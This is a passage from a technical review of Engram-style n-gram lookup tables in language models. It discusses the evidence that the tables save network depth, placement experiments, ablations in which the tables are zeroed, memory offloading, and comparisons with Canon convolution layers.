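where $I_j$ contains the five most similar baseline blocks. Block 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about block 12 of the baseline. The formula exaggerates depth at the very bottom of the network, since five different blocks have an average number of at least 3, and even two identical models would appear to differ at block 1. That can't explain a shift from 5 to 12.

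A more serious limitation is that the researchers took all these vectors from the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most. The shift could be much smaller for other tokens. Similar representations also don't show that the remaining blocks do more useful work.

Removing blocks is a more direct test. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this with a related module that forms its keys from the residual stream instead of the token IDs. CKA suggested a gain of two to three blocks in the middle of their 24-block model, but they removed only one. With the module, the 23-block model averaged 52.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the 24-block baseline without it and 52.9% for the 24-block model with it. The 23-block model scored below the baseline on PIQA and MMLU, but the MMLU result means little because both models scored below the 25% expected from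 guessing.

This shows that the module can compensate for a missing block, but not that it does so by doing what that block would have done. Any useful addition might raise the average by as much. Without a 23-block model that lacks the module, it's also unclear how much one block contributes.

### Where to put the table

If the table is meant to save the early blocks work, it should be placed early. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a 12-block model with 3 billion parameters and a loss of 1.808. Adding 1.6 billion table parameters, split between blocks 2 and 6, lowered the loss to 1.768. This drop of 0.040 is larger than the 0.012 in the 27-billion-parameter comparison, but here the tables were added without removing any experts, so part of the drop may be due to the model's larger size.

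When all the table parameters were in one block, block 2 gave the lowest loss, 1.770. Later blocks did worse, as the theory predicts, but so did block 1. The module acts before attention, so in block 1 the stream contains only the current token's embedding. The gate then has no information about the context beyond what is already in the key, so its value can't depend on which meaning of "the bank" applies. By block 2, one attention layer has added some context. The four branches also need to develop different contents before their separate gates become useful.

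A larger set of experiments casts doubt on this pattern. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, moved a table of fixed size through a mixture-of-experts model at Alibaba:

| Position of the table | Loss | Average over nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| Block 1 | 1.541 | 47.30 |
| Block 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| Block 4 | 1.544 | 46.89 |
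| Block 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| Block 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| Block 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |

Placing the table at block 25 gives the same loss as placing it at block 1 or 2, even though all the earlier blocks then run without its phrases. Most of the improvement in these models therefore probably comes from the added memory itself, wherever it is. Block 2 has the best benchmark average, but block 25 beats block 4, so small differences in the averages may be noise. The Qwen Team chose block 2 largely because the computer can fetch the table's rows while the first block is running.

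They also repeated the equal-size comparison. Moving a quarter of the parameters from experts to tables lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, while moving half lowered it only to 1.201. These results agree with the optimum that Cheng and colleagues found, but benchmark scores were not clearly better than with experts alone.

Longer training may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen models trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 in DeepSeek's comparison, which gave their experts more time to learn the same phrases. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the average gain from the latent table shrank from 1.4 points after 35 billion tokens to 0.4 points after 140 billion, though the two averages cover somewhat different benchmarks.

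### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also set the tables' output to zero after training the 27-billion-parameter model. On factual questions, the model kept 29 to 44% of its original score, and the least on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept 81 to 93%. The model evidently retrieves many facts through the tables but relies on attention to use the supplied text.

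They point out that switching off a part creates a mismatch with training, since the rest of the model had never worked without it. The baseline, which has no tables, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA. The Engram model scored 50.7 with its tables on and kept 29% of that, or about 15, with them off. A model can therefore store nearly as many of these facts in its experts, and the Engram model stored them in its tables because the tables were available.

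DeepSeek has since built Engram into a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in its tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the module as having tables in blocks 2 and 15 and keys of two, three and four tokens, but no short convolution. Setting these tables to zero lowered accuracy on PopQA by 36.8 points, from 52.4%. The answers were still well formed but contained the wrong facts.

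Their measurements also show which lookups matter. One question was who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel by Anthony Burgess. The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". With the tables compressed to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Burgess.

Chen, Li and colleagues used each lookup's gate and the size of the vector it fetched to estimate the lookup's contribution across 4,000 such questions. Among the two-token lookups in block 2, rows that had come up more than a thousand times in a sample of 115 million tokens accounted for 32% of lookups but only 3.8% of the estimated contribution. Rows that had never come up in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the estimated contribution. Obscure names are overrepresented in PopQA, but gates also tended to be smaller for frequent rows in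 ordinary English, Chinese and program code, though sometimes only very slightly.

Engram's most important role in this model therefore seems to be supplying information about rare names. That doesn't fit well with the idea that it mainly saves the work of rebuilding common phrases. It could still save depth on rare names, since a model has to assemble them too.

The gates for the same row can differ greatly between contexts. In block 15, the sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A table without a gate would add the same vector in both contexts.

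### What the rows contain

The table's vectors can come from a larger pretrained model instead of being learned from scratch. Cheng, Guan and colleagues ran the million most frequent 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams through such a model and stored its internal state at the last token of each. By that token, the larger model has at least partly combined the phrase's tokens into one representation. With these frozen states as table entries, and ordinary Engram for everything else, the average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 52.43 to 53.86.

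This gives some support to the idea that ready-made phrases are useful to a model. But the states came from a 35-billion-parameter model that had already trained on far more text, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from not having to assemble the phrases and how much from the extra knowledge.

Other successors let phrases share parts of their entries. Ordinary Engram shares rows only when keys collide, so what it learns about one phrase doesn't carry over to similar ones. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding more hash tables improved the loss only modestly, while enlarging a set of components shared among n-grams gave more consistent gains. Yang, Zhou and colleagues likewise build each entry from a shared dictionary of vectors, with a separate gate for every dictionary vector. The gates can then keep the financial component of "the bank" and suppress the other. Their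 version scored 58.3% on the hardest retrieval test with the 340-million-parameter model, against 15.0% for ordinary Engram and 22.1% for no table. It also worked well in the middle blocks, further evidence that a table doesn't have to come early to be useful.

### Tables outside the GPU

Much of Engram's appeal is practical, because its tables can stay in a server's ordinary memory. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, whose Engram tables take up 189 GiB, through its commercial service on September 10, 2026. For each token, the model reads only 48 rows of 256 numbers each, or 12,288 of the tables' 196 billion numbers. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the server can fetch them while an earlier block is running. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, can't select its experts until it has computed the relevant residual stream. The serving software SGLang can run V4.1-Flash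 with the tables in either ordinary or GPU memory (LMSYS, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion and kept the whole table in ordinary memory. The model then processed 2.8% fewer tokens per second. Such a small slowdown is a reason to use the tables even if they don't save any depth. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that came out of the Qwen experiments, also has a 51-billion-parameter table in block 2.

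Larger tables don't help indefinitely. When the Qwen Team enlarged its table tenfold without removing any experts, the loss kept falling, from 1.553 to 1.526, and scores on Chinese benchmarks rose, but accuracy on MATH dropped from 37.4% to 35.3%.

### Nearby tokens without a table

A short convolution gives each position access to its neighbors without storing any phrases. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) calls its version a Canon layer. It adds to the residual stream a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and three preceding positions:

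$$h'_t=h_t+w_0\odot h_t+w_1\odot h_{t-1}+w_2\odot h_{t-2}+w_3\odot h_{t-3}$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are the same at every position and for every text. Similar layers can go before the attention layer, before the MLP, or inside either of them. On synthetic tasks, Canon layers let models handle reasoning two to four times as deep.

A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), notes that even fixed random weights had given large gains. Access to the neighbors therefore seems to matter more than exactly how they are mixed. As with the mixed keys that Olsson and colleagues tested, a Canon layer before the first attention layer should in principle let a single attention layer perform induction. In the sequel's still unfinished implementation, the Canon layers before attention and before the MLP together added only 3.2 to 3.6% to the time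 of a training step.

Canon layers store no facts, so they can't supply the author of *The Pianoplayers*. But Engram's rows, like Canon layers, give each position information about the tokens just before it. Some of Engram's benefit could therefore come from easier access to nearby tokens rather than from stored phrases or saved depth. Adding Engram to a model that already has Canon layers would help separate these effects.
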